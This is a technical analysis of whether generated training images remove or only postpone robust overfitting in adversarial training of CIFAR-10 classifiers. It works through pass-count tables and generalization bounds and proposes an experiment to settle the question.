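These are measurements of finished networks, and a difference of two or three directions is small. Robustness also doesn't require using fewer directions. When training on original images, aligning the classifier with the diffusion model's features (DRA) raised the number needed for clean accuracy from 14 to 42 and also improved robust accuracy.

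## Is robust overfitting removed or only postponed?

Published experiments do not settle whether generated data removes robust overfitting or only postpones it. With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline in robust accuracy disappears from the CIFAR-10 learning curves. But those runs all ended early by one measure, because the network had used each training image far fewer times on average than the overfitted networks had when their robust accuracy peaked.

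### The two positions

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that EDM data "eliminates robust overfitting", but in their results they use the weaker verbs "alleviated" and "mitigates". The two wordings imply different outcomes for longer training runs.

Robust overfitting is removed if, with a large enough generated set, robust accuracy never falls noticeably below its peak, however long training continues. It is only postponed if robust accuracy eventually falls for every fixed set of images and adding images just delays the fall. A single clear decline would refute removal for a set of that size, but a flat curve is evidence against postponement only if training ran long enough for a delayed decline to appear.

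The claim that extra data removes robust overfitting, rather than only postponing it, has spread. Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that robust overfitting "completely disappears" with 500,000 extra photographs. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) cites them and Wang and colleagues for the statement that training on synthetic data "does not exhibit robust overfitting". Its experiments select one million images from a set of two million and train for a fixed number of steps, so the network sees each image twice as often. If the decline in robust accuracy is only postponed, it would reappear first in experiments like these. Huang and colleagues are more careful and call the approach arguably the most effective way so far to mitigate robust overfitting.

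A decline, even a postponed one, might also be temporary. Dong and colleagues regard robust overfitting as the early part of an epoch-wise double descent, in which test performance worsens and then improves with further training. Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena. In their experiments, performance followed a double descent curve as network size increased, but longer training reduced robustness at every size.

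### Passes at the peak

Wang and colleagues report the epoch at which each run did best but not how often the network had used each image by then. That number follows from the best epoch. After $E$ epochs with $G$ generated images, the average number of passes over all the images, original and generated together, is

$$\text{average passes} = \frac{50{,}000\,E}{50{,}000 + G}$$

The table shows the results of this formula for their 400-epoch runs. It also splits the passes at the best epoch between the two kinds of images, using the original-to-generated ratio of 0.3.

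| Generated images | Best epoch | Passes per original image | Passes per generated image | Average passes at best epoch | Average passes at end of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91 | 91 | – | 91 | 400 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 51 | 120 | 86 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 82 | 96 | 91 | 133 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 110 | 64 | 73 | 80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 119 | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 million | 394 | 118 | 14 | 19 | 19 |

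In the first three rows, the best epoch triples, while the average number of passes at that epoch stays between 86 and 91. The run with 200,000 images peaked at 73 passes and ended at 80. All four runs that declined peaked after roughly 70 to 90 passes. The runs with 500,000 and one million images ended at 36 and 19 passes, and even the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million images made only six.

This is what we would expect if robust overfitting were only postponed. The two long-schedule runs without generated data are also consistent with postponement, since doubling the training length moved the peak only from epoch 86 to epoch 88.

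The number of passes may also explain why the drops got smaller as the sets grew. After its peak, the run without generated data made another 309 passes over its images. The run with 50,000 generated images made about 115, the one with 100,000 made 42, and the one with 200,000 made seven. The small drop in that last run could be the beginning of a much larger one. Anyone who had stopped the 50,000-image run at epoch 150 would probably have concluded that 50,000 images were enough to prevent robust overfitting.

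### How much weight can the count bear?

The pattern is based on very few runs. Wang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the million-image setting, and they chose the best epoch using 1,024 validation images, so each peak could be off by many epochs. Only the first three rows are very informative, because the learning rate schedule affects the others.

All of these runs lower the learning rate to zero by epoch 400. Lowering it usually raises accuracy for a while, which moves the peak toward the end of the run. On a plain cosine schedule, the learning rate at epoch 365 is only 2% of its starting value, so the 200,000-image run may have peaked there mostly because of the schedule. The larger sets all peak between epochs 394 and 399, almost certainly for that reason. If more data only weakened the overfitting, the peak would also move later, up to the end of training, and the similar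 number of passes in the first rows could be a coincidence.

It is also unclear why a network should respond to the average number of passes over all images. The number of passes at the peak varies from 51 to 110 for original images and from 64 to 120 for generated ones. The averages still roughly agree when each image is weighted by how often it is drawn in training, which gives 91, 99, 92 and 78 for the first four rows. These are also expected values. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues sampled with replacement, so in the million-image run some generated images appeared far more often than 14 times and others far less.

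Weight averaging and label smoothing were the same in every row, so they can't explain why the peak moves. They could still affect how many passes it takes to reach the peak, so the figure of 70 to 90, which comes from one training recipe, may not hold for others.

### Evidence against postponement

In the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million generated images, robust accuracy did not fall after about 480 uses of each original photograph. Without generated data, it began to fall after about 90 uses. Repeating the original photographs is therefore not enough to cause the decline when most of each batch is new images.

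Supporters of postponement can reply that the decline will come once the network has seen the generated images often enough to memorize them too. In the 50,000-image run, the decline began when each photograph had appeared only 51 times, but each generated image had appeared 120 times. In the 20-million-image run, each generated image appeared about five times. The 480 uses of each photograph rule out a simple version of postponement based on the photographs alone, but not this one.

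Repetition may also be harmless for some images. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked training examples by quality and trained on the better half, which produced almost no robust overfitting. Removing examples at random did not help, and robust overfitting usually remained prominent whatever the size of the set. Assuming each epoch was one pass through the training set, the network saw each high-quality image as often as it would have when training on the full set. If robust overfitting depended only on the number of passes, it would have occurred in both cases.

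This result makes the million-image runs harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues kept only the fifth of their images that an ordinary classifier was most confident about. Training might be able to repeat such a set more times before overfitting than an unfiltered one. Overfitting can still occur with generated images. When 50,000 or 100,000 of them were added, robust accuracy still fell more than five points from its peak, even though they made up 70% of each batch.

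### What theory predicts

Some theoretical work supports the idea that long enough training on a fixed set ends in memorization. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a two-layer convolutional network on 20 artificial examples, each containing a useful feature and random noise. The network partly learned the feature, then memorized the noise in every example. It reached 100% robust accuracy on the training examples, but on new examples its robust accuracy was 17.5% and its clean accuracy 98.5%. However, training on 20 examples is very different from training on millions of images.

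Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derived a bound that includes both the length of training and the number of images. They asked how much the trained weights can change when one training example is replaced. If the answer is "very little", the network can't depend much on any single example, and its training and test performance must be close. For a convex loss, $T$ training steps of fixed size $\alpha$, and $n$ training examples, they obtain

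$$\text{excess risk} \le \frac{D^2}{T\alpha} + T\alpha\left(\frac{2L^2}{n} + L\eta\right) + L^2\alpha$$

The excess risk is how much worse the trained model does on new data than the best possible one. $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The constant $\eta$ is proportional to the perturbation limit, so $L\eta$ is zero in ordinary training.

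The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second grows. The bound is lowest at

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}$$

More images make $2L^2/n$ smaller and move $T^*$ later, which is consistent with postponement. But $L\eta$ does not depend on $n$, so even with unlimited data $T^*$ rises only to $D/(\alpha\sqrt{L\eta})$, after which the bound gets worse again. Read literally, the bound implies that more data can postpone the decline only up to that point.

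The long runs give little support to that reading. The bound depends on the total step size, $T\alpha$. If the learning rate followed a plain cosine curve, the total step size of the 2,400-epoch run was about 14 times what the 400-epoch run without generated data had reached at its peak. The longer run used about 400 times as many distinct images. For $T^*$ to move that far, $L\eta$ would have to be less than 0.3% of $2L^2/n$ on CIFAR-10 alone. $L\eta$ would then be far too small to cause the overfitting that Xiao and colleagues use it to explain.

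The bound is also only an upper limit on the risk, so it can rise while the network's real accuracy stays flat. It assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Xiao and colleagues derive a similar bound without that assumption, but it is still an upper limit. The formula is a reason to take postponement seriously, but it does not predict when, or whether, a particular network's accuracy will decline.

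### The experiment that would decide

If the decline starts after 73 to 91 average passes, the formula above gives the epoch at which it should appear for each amount of generated data.

| Generated images | Epochs for 73 passes | Epochs for 91 passes | Longest CIFAR-10 run by Wang and colleagues | Average passes in that run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 400 epochs | 36 |
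| 1 million | 1,530 | 1,910 | 800 epochs | 38 |
| 5 million | 7,370 | 9,190 | 1,600 epochs | 16 |
| 20 million | 29,300 | 36,500 | 2,400 epochs | 6 |
| 50 million | 73,100 | 91,100 | 2,000 epochs | 2 |

Testing the 20-million-image set directly would take more than two months on four A100 GPUs, so the smaller sets are much more practical. If robust overfitting is only postponed, robust accuracy should peak by about epoch 1,000 with 500,000 images and by about epoch 1,900 with a million.

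A run should go well beyond the predicted peak. If it lasted only 1,000 epochs on a cosine schedule, the learning rate would reach zero just as the decline was due, so the weights would barely be changing by then. With 500,000 images and 2,000 epochs, the learning rate would still be at half its starting value at epoch 1,000, and the network would finish with an average of 182 passes per image. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, this would take about 115 hours, compared with 138 hours for their own 2,400-epoch run.

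A run by Wang and colleagues would serve as a good control. They trained the same network for 2,000 epochs with 20 million unfiltered generated images, a ratio of 0.2 and batches of 2,048, and its robust accuracy did not decline. The new run could keep those settings but use a random 500,000 of the 20 million images. Each photograph would still appear about 400 times. The only difference would be that each generated image appeared 160 times instead of four.

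A decline of several points in robust accuracy would show that 500,000 images had only postponed the overfitting in the 400-epoch run. The 100,000-image run lost more than five points in the 42 passes after its peak, and repeated runs differ by only about a tenth of a point, so a similar decline would be easy to detect. A flat curve would be strong evidence against the pass-count version of postponement, though accuracy could still decline later. A second run with a constant learning rate would help rule out effects of the schedule. Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant rate of 0.01 and still saw robust accuracy fall, so the decline doesn't require a changing rate.

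Extending the 200,000-image run to 800 epochs, or 160 average passes, would be a check that needs even less compute. That set already produces a small drop. If the drop grew to several points, it would support the idea that the original run ended too soon.

### How close have published runs come?

The nearest CIFAR-10 run used a million images for 800 epochs, or an average of 38 passes per image. It reached 63.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% after 400 epochs with smaller batches. This improvement after twice as many passes mildly supports the view that robust overfitting is removed. But the earliest decline in other experiments began after about twice as many passes as this run completed, and Wang and colleagues reported only the checkpoint chosen by early stopping.

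The paper's SVHN run may have come closer to the point where robust overfitting begins. It trained for 800 epochs on SVHN's 73,257 training images and a million generated ones. If each epoch made 73,257 draws, each image was drawn about 55 times on average. Robust overfitting starts early on SVHN without generated data, so this network might well have reached that point. The paper gives only one robust accuracy for the run, 61.85%. The last checkpoint could show whether a decline had begun.

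Other long runs used so many images that they barely repeated them. Gowal and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images, which is about one average pass. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer for 10,000 epochs, making about ten passes over 50 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues drew 500 million images from a set of about 300 million distinct images, which is fewer than two passes. These runs show that training can continue for a very long time when most images are new or nearly new, but they provide little evidence about heavy repetition.

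### Could larger networks bring the decline back?

A larger network can probably memorize an image in fewer passes. If memorization causes the decline in robust test accuracy, a training set that prevents the decline in a WRN-28-10 might not prevent it in a network ten times as large.

Without generated data, making a network larger does not seem to make it less robust. The larger networks of Rice and colleagues also overfitted, but still ended up more robust. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width separately and found that increasing either helped, with or without extra photographs. A WRN-46-15 outperformed a WRN-28-20 that took about as long to train, by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 with extra photographs. But they stopped training these networks early, so the comparison covers only peak robustness.

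Scaling studies with generated data have the same limitation or avoid repetition altogether. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the loss function and weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more, once they added a million generated images. This would make sense if there was less overfitting for those techniques to correct. But their longest runs made only about 19 passes over the data, and they used early stopping throughout.

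Bartoldson and colleagues showed their networks almost every image only once. Some images were repeated when interrupted jobs restarted, but a run without repeats gave practically the same result. They did find that a small network, with 6 million parameters, underfitted the largest sets and had a higher loss than their formula predicted. According to their formulas, network size and the number of images should grow at roughly equal rates when the images are good. Anyone who does this with newly generated images will never make many passes over the same ones, so the question of a delayed decline would not come up.

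*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does. With a fixed set of images, their accuracy and certified robustness leveled off as training got longer. Adding generated images helped, but the gains eventually faded unless the network also grew, perhaps partly because the generated images were of lower quality. These networks have trouble fitting even their training data, so they are a poor test of whether extra capacity causes overfitting.

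The most relevant published case for ordinary adversarial training is a WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a million DDPM images for 800 epochs. It has over seven times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10, and its training also passed over each image 38 times on average. It reached 64.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but that figure also comes from early stopping. Running the 500,000-image experiment on both architectures would show whether the larger one peaks after fewer passes.

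### Would an unlimited supply of images prevent it?

A generator can in principle supply new images at every training step. Gowal and colleagues define their objective over the generator's whole distribution, but they create a fixed set in advance because that is more efficient. If the generated images were new at every step, the network could not memorize any of them through repetition, so postponement as defined above would no longer apply to them.

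Some runs already come close to using each generated image only once. In the 400-epoch run with 50 million images, most draws are images the network has not been trained on before. Bartoldson and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 6,000 epochs in a single pass over 300 million generated images, and their network was more robust than the best one by Wang and colleagues. If robustness also declines in single-pass training, the decline did not prevent a very good result.

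The remaining risk comes from the generator, which learned from 50,000 photographs. If it had memorized them and produced only copies, an unlimited supply of its images would be equivalent to the original training set, and robust overfitting should return. The nearest-neighbor tests suggest that good diffusion models are far from this extreme, but they don't rule out a bias toward the training images.

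A generator can also produce an endless variety of images that differ systematically from real photographs. A classifier would then keep getting better at the generator's images, but might eventually lose robustness on real ones. The gap of more than 50 points for the network trained only on BigGAN images shows how large the mismatch can be. Keeping some original photographs in each batch should limit the problem.

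The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much an unlimited supply is worth. Its data term combines the number of images with a penalty for poor FID. As the number of images grows without limit, only the penalty remains, and it equals the data term for a finite number of images from a perfect generator:

$$D_{\max} = \frac{B}{(Q \cdot \text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}}$$

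With the published fitted constants ($B = 7{,}000$, $Q = 0.007$, $\kappa = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.22$), unlimited images from 20-step EDM are equivalent to about a billion perfect ones, while unlimited images from five-step EDM are equivalent to only about 300,000. The constants are rounded, so these values are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the formula can represent a plateau but not a decline. Still, the values suggest that a good generator would not become the limiting factor until runs were much longer than any so far.

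The 2,400-epoch run made 96 million draws from its generated set. At the speed that Wang and colleagues report, generating a new image for each draw would take about 210 hours on the same four GPUs, roughly one and a half times as long as the training itself. Reusing a stored set a few times takes much less computing time, and five passes over each generated image caused no measurable decline.
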